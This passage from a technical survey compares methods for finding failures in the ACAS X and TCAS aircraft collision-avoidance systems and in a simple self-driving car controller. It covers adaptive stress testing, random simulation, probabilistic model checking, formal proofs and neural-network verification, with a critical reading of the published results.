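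The original reward gave minus infinity to every run without a near collision. Because all such runs scored the same, the search was "largely just using Monte Carlo", as Lee and colleagues put it in 2015. They replaced the infinite penalty with one based on miss distance, the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point. Miss distance is an imperfect guide because a near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment, so a pass 450 feet to the side at the same altitude counts as one but a pass 150 feet directly overhead does not. Among safe runs, the reward is higher for the 150-foot pass overhead than for a pass 510 feet to the side at the same altitude, although the second is only ten feet from counting as a failure.

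The two versions also differ in how they use the tree. The 2015 text describes a search that chooses the best first seed, then searches again for the second, and so on until the encounter ends. The 2020 algorithm always starts from the beginning and returns the best run it found. Both report the same near collisions with the same settings, so it is unclear whether "2,000 iterations" means 2,000 runs per encounter or 2,000 for each of up to 50 steps.

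### Encounters with two and three aircraft

For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues drew starting positions and speeds from a statistical model that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had fitted to radar records of US airspace. They chose starting conditions that made a near collision likely and kept them fixed during each search. Both aircraft carried ACAS X, and the sensors had no noise.

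The disturbances were how the pilots intended to accelerate, turn, climb or descend if no instruction came. These intentions followed the same radar-based model. When ACAS X issued an instruction, called a resolution advisory, the pilot kept flying as intended for five seconds and then obeyed perfectly. The pilot followed later changes to the advisory after three seconds. This version of ACAS X gives only vertical instructions, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", so pilots still turned and changed speed as they intended while obeying.

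The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay. In one of these, ACAS X instructed one aircraft to climb, but it had dropped below the other by the time its pilot reacted, so it climbed towards the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but the pilot's next delay used up the remaining time, and the near collision came 36 seconds into the encounter. Other cases involved a turn at about one and a half times the standard rate, or a level aircraft that suddenly dived or climbed towards another as they were about to pass. Most had several causes.

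The 18% is not a failure rate, because the starts were chosen to be dangerous and the agent steered the pilots. The densities attached to the runs don't give a failure rate either. The run above has a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the one with the fast turn has 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. These densities don't show which run is more likely, because the second run lasts 48 seconds and its density is a product over more draws. Lipkis and Agogino warn that readers easily mistake such tiny figures for proof of exceptionally low risk.

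There was no radar-based model of starting positions for three aircraft, so Lee and colleagues spaced them evenly around a circle, flying towards the centre. Without intervention, they would meet after about 40 seconds. The search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters.

The search exposed a weakness in the design of ACAS X. When the system issues an advisory, it also sends a message to the other aircraft so that the two don't both climb or both descend. Each message coordinates only two aircraft, so when there are three, one may receive conflicting messages from the other two. Normally that aircraft stays level and the others fly around it. But the search found encounters in which all three received conflicting messages. All three then got the same vertical instruction and closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. In the published example, the near collision occurs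 after 38 seconds.

The developers already knew about this problem, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on it. But the search still found a real flaw using only seeds, a reward and a simulator whose state it couldn't read. That is better evidence for the method than the near collisions caused by wild flying, because wild flying would defeat almost any system.

Lee and colleagues also compared the tree search with random testing on a laptop, giving both methods the same computing time rather than the same number of runs. The time spent managing the tree therefore counted as part of the search. As the time limit rose, the tree search found near collisions in more of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, while random testing found none at any limit they tried. Both methods draw seeds from the same distribution, so the difference must come from how the tree search chooses which openings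 to continue. The comparison doesn't show that tree search is the best method, because Lee and colleagues mention but didn't test importance sampling and the cross-entropy method, two established ways of making rare events come up more often.

### Running two systems on the same seeds

A new system can be safer overall and still fail where the old one would have succeeded. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for such cases in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* by running two copies of the simulator side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS. Both copies received the same seed at each step, so the pilots did the same things as long as the two systems gave the same advice. Once the advice differed, the situations diverged and the same seed could lead to different manoeuvres.

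The reward adds the usual terms for the first system, ACAS X, and reverses them for the second, TCAS. A near collision with ACAS X earns the bonus, while one with TCAS subtracts the same amount. If TCAS avoids a near collision, a larger miss distance increases the reward. The total also includes the log-densities from both copies of the simulator. The agent can treat the pair as a single simulator that takes seeds, so the tree search needed no changes.

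Lee and colleagues describe the result as the most likely path on which one system fails and the other doesn't, but the published reward ranks such paths differently. Each one earns the same bonus plus the miss distance under the second system, TCAS. If distances are in feet, a path on which the aircraft pass ten feet farther apart under TCAS outranks one that is 22,000 times as likely (e¹⁰). The likelihood term also counts each disturbance twice until the two copies diverge, because both draw the same ones, so it penalizes an unusual early manoeuvre more heavily than the disturbance model justifies. The paths found are still failures, but others may be more likely.

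In each direction, they searched from 2,700 starting encounters and kept the ten best runs from each search, for a total of 27,000 runs. One search took three hours on a single processor, so each direction took about 8,100 processor-hours.

| Search | Starting encounters | Runs returned | Runs with a near collision | Starting encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 100 | 18 | 18 |
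| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS as baseline | 2,700 | 27,000 | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X as baseline | 2,700 | 27,000 | 39 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that the search found 39% more failing runs for TCAS. The number of starts that led to a failure, in the last column, is a better measure because the ten best runs of one search tend to be small variations on each other. TCAS failed from more than twice as many starts, but the numbers are small. If the two systems were equally easy to break, 32 starts would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 22 about one time in twenty. Lee and colleagues note that the result agrees in direction with earlier studies based on random simulation, which are much stronger evidence about which system is safer.

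The individual cases show that the systems differ because ACAS X waits longer before it alerts, which avoids many unnecessary alerts. In one encounter, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X instructed both to level off, but they couldn't do so before they crossed in altitude. It then strengthened its instructions in the original directions, which now pushed the aircraft together. In the simulator copy that used TCAS, the system issued no alerts and the aircraft passed safely.

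In a nearly head-on encounter at the same altitude, TCAS issued its first advisories just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so obeying them brought the two closer. It reversed the advisories, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots reacted, and then a third time, when the near collision occurred. ACAS X issued its advisories slightly earlier and did not change them. Lee and colleagues suggest that ACAS X's better method of estimating the other aircraft's vertical speed may have helped.

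### Searches that find nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search returned a run without a near collision. Either no sequence of pilot manoeuvres could have produced one from that starting point, or the search missed it, and the output does not show which. In the timed comparison, some of the searches that found no near collision had certainly missed one, since the number found kept rising with computing time.

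When neither method finds a failure, random testing is more informative than tree search, because enough runs without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate. Tree search sets no such limit, since it chooses later runs based on earlier ones. A developer can reasonably take some reassurance from an extensive search that finds no failures, especially if the same search has found failures in similar systems, but can't quantify that reassurance.

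### Failures that the simulator exaggerates

Any search of this kind looks for weak points in the simulator as well as in the system. Real ACAS X units issue a traffic alert, warning pilots of a nearby aircraft, well before the first advisory. The simulated pilots received no such alerts, so they were more likely than real ones to dive suddenly at an aircraft that was about to pass. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes these failures look more common than they are.

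The five-second delay caused a similar problem. During the delay, a simulated pilot flies as if no advisory had come. The agent could then make the pilot accelerate hard in the wrong direction, which real pilots don't normally do. The ACAS X team already knew about this case and wanted to see others, so Lee and colleagues added a heavy penalty for it in the differential search. The penalty made the results more useful, but it also let the testers' expectations shape what the search could find.

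The simulator also rules out some failures that happen in real flight. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory. The simulator cannot reproduce that accident because its pilots always obey the advisory after a fixed delay. Its sensors are noiseless, so it also excludes every failure that begins with a bad reading. Katz and colleagues consider flight tests essential too, because simulation may not capture the full complexity of real operations. An engineer reading the results has to consider both whether each failure would occur in the real world and what the disturbance model leaves out.

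### Later work in aviation

The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018, and Lee and colleagues say their results contributed to the certification case. Researchers then applied the method to other aircraft systems, including the component of an airliner's navigation computer that predicts the aircraft's path (*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, 2020).

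Researchers at NASA and elsewhere also replaced the tree search, using a neural network trained to choose the disturbances (Lipkis, Lee and colleagues, 2022, *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*). They tested a version of ACAS X for small drones, for which a near collision means coming within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically, and found that the network performed significantly better than the tree search. In slides from 2023, Lipkis and Agogino report that a trained policy produced a failure in 97% of runs with the drone system. This can't be compared directly with the earlier 18%, because the drones and their response delays were different. But a network that receives the positions of the aircraft can apply what it learned in one encounter to another, which avoids the main drawback of seeds. This approach needs a simulator that reveals those positions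 and lets the agent set the pilots' commands, which is more than the original method required.

Two recent aviation projects use related ideas without this tree search. *AutoODD* (2025) looks for failures in AirTrack, a camera-based system that detects other aircraft. It uses Bayesian search, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses that model to pick the next test. Combinations of weather, season and background make these tests difficult, rather than the pilots' actions.

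*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator for training and assessing AI air traffic controllers. The simulator has a standard interface for reinforcement learning, and seeds make all its scenarios reproducible. A seed that fixes a whole scenario is enough to replay a failure exactly, but a tree search also needs to change the seed partway through a run, for example to keep the first twenty seconds of a dangerous encounter and vary what happens next.

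## The same aircraft system under mass simulation, model checking and proof

Stress testing was only a small part of the work on ACAS X. Other teams ran the system through millions of random simulated encounters, checked every state of a simplified model, or proved theorems about how the aircraft move. The teams studied the same system, though in different versions, so we can compare their methods fairly directly.

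### Millions of random encounters

The usual measure of a collision-avoidance system is its *risk ratio*, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Recorded flights contain too few near collisions to estimate this ratio, so testers fit a statistical model to radar data and use it to generate new encounters.

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes a study of this kind. EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic organisation, took statistics from 22,876 close encounters in 12 million flight hours of radar data and used them to generate nine million artificial encounters. In each artificial encounter, the two aircraft passed within 500 feet of each other horizontally, so only vertical separation could prevent a near collision. EUROCONTROL then simulated these encounters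 with TCAS and with ACAS Xa, the variant of ACAS X for airliners, under various assumptions about equipment, pilots and sensor noise. The roughly 140 million combinations took three months to run.

Two American evaluations had appeared while the design was still changing, in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) and *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013).

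| Study | Encounters | Risk ratio, TCAS | Risk ratio, ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and colleagues | US | 8.96% | 4.80% |
| Holland and colleagues | US | 3.60% | 1.48% |
| EUROCONTROL | Europe, all | about 4.9% | 3.7–4.2% |
| EUROCONTROL | Europe, both aircraft equipped | under 0.2% | under 0.2% |

A risk ratio depends on the encounters as well as the system, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The two European rows show how much the encounters matter: nearly all the remaining risk comes from meetings with an aircraft that has no collision-avoidance system. (The 2012 article gives the safety gain once as 47% and once as 54%. Its two ratios imply 46%, and 54% is the share of the TCAS risk that remains.)

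Holland and colleagues also separate near collisions that the system failed to prevent from those it caused. For TCAS, the unresolved cases amounted to 1.90% of the original risk and the induced ones to 1.62%. ACAS X reduced these to 0.67% and 0.81%, which means it caused more than half of the near collisions that remained.

With enough runs, random simulation can also locate a weakness. EUROCONTROL found that ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system. The difference was so small in absolute terms that EUROCONTROL devoted 6.9 million of its nine million encounters to this altitude band. It traced the problem to vertical chases, in which both aircraft climb or descend together. ACAS Xa's advisories to level off sometimes took one aircraft across the other's altitude. ACAS Xa was still safer overall, especially when one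 pilot ignored the advisory. In those encounters, it cut the risk by up to 47%. According to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, it is the only ACAS X variant that tests have shown to perform as well as the current TCAS version in European airspace.

The accuracy of these figures depends on the encounter model. The nine million artificial encounters add no information about rare behaviour to the 22,876 real ones, apart from the assumptions used to recombine them. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that its previous model did not adequately cover encounters like the one over Überlingen. In one comparison, ACAS Xa caused 39% more vertical deviations of over 300 feet than TCAS on replayed radar tracks, but 24% fewer on model encounters. EUROCONTROL trusts the radar tracks more. It also reports that two faults in the surveillance software of recent TCAS units appeared only in service, despite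 careful validation.

Realistic traffic rarely produces the hardest cases, so aviation testers also build difficult encounters on purpose. An FAA centre simulated about 8.4 million of these for TCAS, and Lincoln Laboratory analysed them. No system could be expected to resolve some of them, such as those in which the other aircraft manoeuvres hard just as TCAS has chosen its advice.

### Turning two aircraft into 4.8 million states

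A model checker needs transitions it can list or analyze. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker define the simplest probabilistic model, a Markov chain, as a set of states with a matrix that gives the probability *P*(*s*, *s*′) of moving from any state *s* to any state *s*′. An MDP becomes a Markov chain once a fixed policy determines every action, and the ACAS X table is such a policy.

The designers computed that table from an MDP that was already an explicit model. Kochenderfer and colleagues say it may need as many as 10 million states. The possible trajectories through it outnumber the particles in the universe, yet the calculation takes about ten minutes. It works backwards in time, as in the braking-car example, and processes each state once, however many paths lead to it.

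In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) rebuilt both the model and the table from published descriptions of an earlier version. Their state contains the height difference between the aircraft, the climb rate of each, the last advisory and whether the pilot is following it. The run starts 40 seconds before the aircraft would be at the same horizontal position, and a near collision occurs if they are then within 100 feet vertically. The model therefore has no turns and no sensor errors, and the other aircraft carries no collision-avoidance system.

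The pilot in this model is less reliable than the one in the stress tests, who always obeyed after five seconds. Each second, the pilot has a one-in-six chance of starting to follow a new advisory, or one in five for a stronger advisory. After ten seconds, 16% of pilots have not responded to an ordinary advisory.

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou took two further steps to make the model discrete. First, they replaced the two aircraft's random accelerations, which are normally distributed in the continuous version, with five possibilities per second: no push, or a push of 5.2 feet per second squared, up or down, on one of the two aircraft. These have the same standard deviation as the original, but they never push both aircraft in the same second.

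The second step put heights and climb rates on a grid. The next state usually falls between grid points, so the model moves to one of the surrounding points at random, with closer points more likely. This adds randomness that real flight doesn't have. Suppose the height difference shrinks steadily by 250 feet per minute, or about 4 feet per second. On a grid with heights 100 feet apart, the model turns this into a 4% chance of a 100-foot jump each second. After 24 seconds the average change is correct, at 100 feet, but in 36% of runs the height difference hasn't changed.

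The coarsest grid has 21 values for each of the three continuous quantities, 13 combinations of advisory and pilot state, and 40 time steps, which gives 21³ × 13 × 40 = 4,815,720 states. Refining or extending the model leads to state-space explosion. Spacing the points five times more closely gives 535,756,520 states, 111 times as many. Adding a third aircraft with its own height and climb rate would multiply the number of states in even the coarsest model by 441, to about 2.1 billion.

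Symbolic model checkers can delay the state explosion by representing large sets of states with compact formulas, often stored as binary decision diagrams, instead of listing each state. But the diagrams can also grow too large. *Improving Efficiency of Symbolic Model Checking* describes how this happened with the requirements for TCAS, and how changes to the algorithms and the model reduced the time and memory by orders of magnitude. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou could load a simplified ACAS X model as a diagram in PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, but PRISM could not analyse it and they gave up after ten minutes.

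They wrote their own checker instead. Because time only moves forward, it keeps only one of the 40 time steps in memory, which cuts memory use to 2.5% of the full amount. It also calculates transition probabilities as needed, so it never stores the transition matrix. The transition function is still explicit, because the program can list every possible next state with its probability.

### What the model checker found

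Von Essen and Giannakopoulou wrote their requirements in a logic for probabilistic models and calculated how likely each event was from every starting state.

The first event was a near collision, which had a probability of 6.92 × 10⁻⁴ from the worst starting state. When the pilot always responded at once, the highest probability fell to 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times lower, so nearly all the risk in this model comes from slow or missing responses. The stress tests could not have shown this, because their pilots responded after a fixed delay.

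The checker also produced likely examples of near collisions in which pilots respond promptly. In one, the ACAS X aircraft is 1,000 feet below the other and climbing fast enough to pass well above it, so ACAS X gives no advisory. With 22 seconds left, the other aircraft starts to climb too. Seven seconds later, ACAS X orders a descent and then strengthens it. At that moment the other aircraft's climb rate begins to fall, and the two end up 100 feet apart. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou found it encouraging that even the most likely failure of this kind requires two well-timed changes by the other aircraft.

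The second event was the absence of an advisory when the probability of a near collision was above 10%. This is certain to happen if two aircraft in level flight are less than 100 feet apart in altitude with less than about 12 seconds to go and no advisory in force. The advisory is missing because of the costs used to compute the table. However, the probability of reaching such a situation was at most 0.3% from any starting state.

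The third was a split advisory, where an alert stops and then starts again. In one example, ACAS X orders a climb for two seconds, cancels it, and a second later orders a descent. Reversing directly from climb to descend carries a larger penalty than issuing a new alert, and cancelling an alert earns a small reward. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suggest that the table may therefore cancel the first advisory and issue a new one, although pilots would find this just as confusing as a reversal.

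An exhaustive check is exact only for the grid on which it runs. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou compared the original table with one that they had computed on a finer grid with adjusted costs:

| Probability of a near collision | On a medium grid | On a very fine grid | In simulation without a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 4.85 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.90 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.48–2.58 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Finer table | 4.19 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.31 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.06–2.16 × 10⁻⁴ |

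The medium grid nearly doubles the original table's risk, probably in part because the grid adds randomness. This error is on the cautious side, but nothing guarantees that it always will be. The finer table has lower risk than the original in every column, but it issued slightly fewer alerts on the medium grid and slightly more on the very fine one. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou therefore recommend making the final comparison between tables in simulation.

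They also found that a finer table can be more dangerous. When they kept the original costs and only refined the grid, near collisions became more likely and alerts less frequent. The table minimises total cost, and with the finer grid the cost of alerts fell by more than the cost of near collisions rose.

In *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016), Genin, Schmidt and colleagues also modelled ACAS X as a Markov chain. For every state in their model, they computed the probability of events such as a near collision and the most likely path to each. Adaptive stress testing looks for the same kind of path, but each search begins from one starting point and can't establish whether a more likely path exists. Genin and colleagues confirmed many of their observations in more detailed simulations of the full system. Using both methods is sensible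 because model checking covers every state in the model, while simulation tests whether a finding still holds with the detail that the model left out.

### Proofs about continuous motion

A theorem prover uses a *hybrid* model, in which differential equations describe the flight and discrete steps describe the advisories. It derives conditions that hold for all real numbers, without using a grid.

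Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude and heading towards each other, and ACAS X tells one to climb. Its pilot waits *d* seconds, accelerates upwards at a rate *a* until the climb rate is *v*, and then holds it. The time needed to gain a height *H* is

*T* = *d* + *H*/*v* + *v*/(2*a*), provided that *H* is at least *v*²/(2*a*).

With a delay of 5 seconds, a height of 100 feet, a climb rate of 25 feet per second and an acceleration of 8 feet per second squared, *T* is 5 + 4 + 1.6 = 10.6 seconds. The advice is safe if it comes more than 10.6 seconds before the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally.

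That conclusion assumes that the other aircraft stays level. If it starts a gentle climb of 600 feet per minute when the advisory comes, it gains 106 feet in the same 10.6 seconds. The two aircraft are then at almost the same altitude again, and the advisory judged safe has led to a near collision.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, proved far more general results of this type. They determined the geometric configurations in which ACAS X's advice is safe under a precise set of assumptions. They then compared these configurations with the advisories of an actual version of ACAS X and found conflicts. A conflict does not always mean a near collision, because the system can correct its advice a second later, but developers can use the conflicts to decide which cases to examine.

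*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) criticises earlier analyses for severely restricting how the other aircraft may move. It treats the encounter as a game between two players who decide independently, and proves conditions under which the ACAS X aircraft can always avoid a collision.

This is a much stronger result about the other aircraft, but a weaker one about ACAS X, because it shows that an escape exists without showing that ACAS X will choose it. In a stress test, only the testing agent is free to choose its actions, because the system it plays against is fixed. A stress test could therefore find a near collision from a position where the theorem guarantees an escape, and both results would be correct.

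### The neural-network version

ACAS Xu, the variant for drones, advises turns. Its lookup tables were very large, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate an early version of them. Each network has 300 units that pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. Once the set of units that output zero is fixed, a verifier only has to do linear arithmetic. But 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ such sets, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

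In 2017 a verifier called Reluplex avoided checking most combinations of unit states by leaving each unit's state undecided for as long as possible and splitting into two cases only when necessary. Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, within the stated ranges of distance and speed. It also found an input that violated another property. The networks have since become a standard benchmark, and newer verifiers answer most of the same queries in seconds.

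Corso and colleagues wrote in 2020 that neural networks with millions of weights were generally too large for formal verification. Verifiers have since handled some networks of that size, but only for narrow questions, such as whether a tiny change to one image can alter the label the network gives it.

Most of this work checks single decisions. A network can pass every such check and still steer a drone into a collision through a series of individually reasonable turns. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant response to commands and an intruder that only flies straight, they found starting positions from which the early prototype's networks led to a collision.

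### What each kind of transition function allows

The model checker and the theorem prover can cover all the behaviour of a model because both work with an explicit transition function, written as a list of next states or as equations. The stress tests had only the FAA's compiled code, which defines the transition function implicitly, so they could find failures but not prove that none remained.

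A verification method is *sound* if every model it declares safe is safe, and *complete* if it verifies every safe model. A search for failures is sound if every failure it reports is real, and complete if it finds a failure whenever one exists.

A stress test is sound with respect to its simulator, because anyone can replay the failing run. It is not complete after any finite number of runs. Lee and colleagues point out that their type of tree search approaches the best solution as the number of runs grows without limit, but this does not show when to stop. Theorem provers are sound for their hybrid models, but if one fails to find a proof, the property may or may not hold. The grid-based checker is sound and complete for its grid. It is neither for continuous flight, because rounding can produce a false failure and a real failure can lie between grid points.

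Each approach therefore missed hazards that another could find. The stress tests produced near collisions that involved turns, and one in which three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages. Neither kind could occur in von Essen and Giannakopoulou's model, which has two aircraft, no turns and no messages. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also analysed a table they had computed themselves, so they would have missed a programming error in the FAA's software. The stress tests would have run the faulty code, but might never have reached the state that triggers the error.

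### Model checkers that run real programs

Exhaustive checking can be possible even when the transition function is implicit. VeriSoft, which Patrice Godefroid developed at Bell Labs in the 1990s, checks programs with concurrent processes, where an error may appear only if the processes' steps happen in a particular order. VeriSoft runs the real program but controls that order. After each run, it restarts the program and tries a different order, until it has covered every order up to a chosen number of steps. It skips orders that differ from one already tried only in the sequence of steps that don't affect each other.

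This is called *stateless* model checking, because the tool stores the list of choices and not the states. To return to an earlier point in a run, it replays the choices from the start, just as the ACAS X stress tests replayed a list of seeds. Java PathFinder, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, instead runs Java programs on its own virtual machine, so it can save a state, return to it and detect when two sequences of choices have led to the same state.

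For the braking car that starts twenty cells away, recognising repeated states cuts the work from 28,656 complete runs to 78 steps, one for each reading in each of the 39 driving states. The difference is far greater for aircraft. With only five possible disturbances per second, as in the grid model, a 40-second encounter has 5⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁷, runs. A tester who cannot see the simulator's state cannot merge any of these runs.

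A tester could also try to reconstruct the hidden states from experiments. Corso and colleagues note that model-checking techniques exist for some black-box systems, but that proving there are no failures may take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of runs.

Reward-guided search runs the same kind of code as VeriSoft and can use the same replay trick, but it chooses the next run differently. VeriSoft goes through the choices systematically, so if it finishes without finding an error, there is none within the chosen depth. Adaptive stress testing instead uses miss distances and the probability of each choice to decide which partial runs to continue. This lets it search spaces far too large to enumerate, but finding no error doesn't guarantee that there is none.

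*Statistical model checking* also needs only a simulator. It tests the system at random against a formally stated requirement and estimates the probability of failure with a stated level of confidence. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou used it for the last column of their comparison. They needed 38,796,000 runs to place the original table's risk between 2.48 and 2.58 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

Unlike the grid model, this method doesn't round the aircraft's motion, but it is as slow as any other random testing at reaching rare events. When the pilot responded promptly, the probability of a near collision in the grid model was at most 2.30 × 10⁻⁸. At that rate, finding one would take about 43 million runs on average.

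## Self-driving cars and the comparison with random search

Some of the researchers who had stress-tested ACAS X went on to test cars. Up to 2021 they mostly used one small scene, in which a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour on an otherwise empty two-lane road while someone tries to cross. The system under test is a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The researchers made it treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle. It doesn't respond to anyone still on the pavement, so the car has little time to brake for a person who steps off the kerb quickly. Koren and colleagues knowingly accepted this weakness because they wanted to show that the search works and weren't trying to build a safe car.

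### What the testing agent saw, chose and earned

At every time step, the testing agent chose six numbers for each pedestrian: acceleration, error in the car's reading of position, and error in its reading of velocity, with one number for each of two directions. The disturbance model was a normal distribution centred on zero, so the average pedestrian keeps walking at the same speed in the same direction, and the average sensor reading is correct. Koren and colleagues chose the spread of the distribution by hand, so the "most likely" collision is only the most likely under a rough guess. They note that a real pedestrian's movements may also depend on where the car is and whether the person is paying attention.

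The state and the form of the action varied from study to study.

| Method | State | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, first study | The list of past seeds | A seed, from which the simulator draws the disturbances |
| Neural network, first study | Each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car | The disturbances themselves |
| Recurrent network, 2019 | The past disturbances and, in one version, the starting conditions | The disturbances themselves |
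| Go-Explore, 2020 | The step number and the latest disturbance, rounded | The disturbances themselves |

Much as with the braking car, the reward heavily penalized runs that ended without a collision and also penalized unlikely disturbances. A collision earned no bonus. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren and colleagues treat the measure of how close a run came to a collision as an optional heuristic.

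In the crossing tests, the heuristic was the distance between car and pedestrian when the run ended. This is a cruder guide than the distance at closest approach, which the aircraft tests used. A run in which the car misses someone by a few centimetres and drives on gets a larger penalty than one in which it stops safely five metres away.

### Tree search against a neural network

In *deep reinforcement learning*, a neural network represents the policy. Here the network took the state as input and output the mean of a normal distribution, from which the program drew the next disturbances. After each batch of 4,000 steps, the training algorithm adjusted the network to make disturbances with higher returns more likely.

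Koren and colleagues compared this network with a tree search over seeds, like the one used on ACAS X. In the first two scenarios, a single pedestrian starts two or four metres from the middle of the car's lane. In the third, one pedestrian starts two metres away and another comes from the opposite side.

| Scenario | Tree search: simulator calls | Tree search: return | Same run with sensor noise set to zero | Network: simulator calls | Network: return |
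|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

The network's collisions scored better in all three scenarios, even against tree-search runs with the sensor noise removed. In the second scenario, the network needed 43% of the tree search's simulator calls, so Koren and colleagues' figure of less than 1% is wrong for that scenario.

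The tree-search figures are also averages over 100 searches, multiplied by 100 to reflect the effort needed for confidence in the result. A single search took about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million calls to reach a collision in the three scenarios. Compared with a single search, the network needed about one-sixth as many calls in the first scenario and one-sixteenth as many in the third. It needed about 43 times as many in the second, where a pedestrian who keeps walking gets hit.

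The comparison also varies both the algorithm and the type of action, because the tree search chose seeds while the network chose disturbances directly. With two pedestrians, one seed fixes both people's movements, so the tree search couldn't change one person's movements independently of the other's, as the network could. Some of the network's advantage therefore comes from choosing disturbances directly, which a tree search can also do.

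### One network for many starting positions

The first network needed the pedestrians' positions as input and was trained for only one starting position, so the tester had to train a new network if the car started 40 metres from the crossing instead of 30. Koren and Kochenderfer removed both limits with their recurrent network, which needs only the past disturbances as input. They also gave one version the starting conditions and drew new ones for every run. The five conditions were the two coordinates of the pedestrian's position, the pedestrian's speed, and the car's position and speed.

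For the comparison, the range of each of the five quantities was split in half, which made 2⁵ = 32 regions, and the other methods were run separately from the centre of each region. Splitting each range into three would take 243 separate searches.

| Method | Regions with a collision | Best return |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 21 | −145.8 |
| Earlier network, which sees positions | 29 | −139.4 |
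| Recurrent network, trained separately for each centre | 30 | −125.5 |
| Recurrent network, trained once, tested at the centres | 25 | −98.9 |
| Recurrent network, trained once, tested throughout each region | 32 | −91.7 |

The network trained once found the most likely collisions, but it found five fewer than the separately trained networks when starting from the centres of the 32 regions. It found collisions for all 32 only when it could also start from other points within them, an option the other methods didn't have. Separate training is still the better choice for testing whether a car can fail from one particular position.

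### Searching without a distance to follow

The distance between a car and a pedestrian is an obvious guide for the search, but other systems may have no such measure. Without one, the agent gets no sign of progress before its first failure. The likelihood term can even make the search harder, because a mature system fails only after unlikely disturbances, and an agent that avoids the penalty for these at each step moves away from failures.

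Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, used an algorithm, Go-Explore, that had set records on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to complete several tasks before earning any points. Go-Explore keeps a pool of "cells", each of which records a situation it has reached and the actions that led there. It picks a cell, favouring those with a high estimated value and few visits, then replays the cell's actions and takes random actions from there.

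In the game, a cell's label is a simplified version of the state. Koren and Kochenderfer instead used the step number and the latest disturbance, rounded, to keep the simulator a black box. In the braking car, this label would be enough as long as the car is moving, because the step number gives the distance and the latest reading gives the counter. The label is much cruder for a pedestrian, whose position depends on every earlier acceleration. Two runs can therefore share a cell even if the pedestrian is in different places, and the pool keeps only the run with the better score or the shorter path. Replay is still exact, because each cell stores its full list of actions.

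They tested three versions of the crossing and gave each method 100 iterations.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance heuristic | Yes | No | No |
| Pedestrian starts at | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Length of run | 50 steps of 0.1 s | 50 steps of 0.1 s | 100 steps of 0.05 s |
| Neural network | Collision | None | None |
| Tree search | Collision | Collision | None |
| Go-Explore | Collision | Collision | Collision |

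The neural network found the most likely collision in the easy version, and the tree search found it in the medium version, so Go-Explore is useful mainly when the other methods find nothing. The experiment doesn't show how much the network depended on the heuristic, because the medium version also moves the pedestrian farther away, and average behaviour no longer leads to a collision. The medium and hard versions give a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the time step and the number of steps.

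### From a cheap simulator to a costly one

Go-Explore's second phase trains a neural network from a single failing run with the *backward algorithm*. Training begins a few steps before the collision, where the collision is easy to find again. The starting point then moves back along the run, so the network only has to learn a few more steps each time. The network's disturbances vary at random during training, so it can leave the original run and find a more likely one. Koren and Kochenderfer used this phase to improve on the collisions found by all three methods, but its batches were ten times as large, so some of the gain may come from the extra computing.

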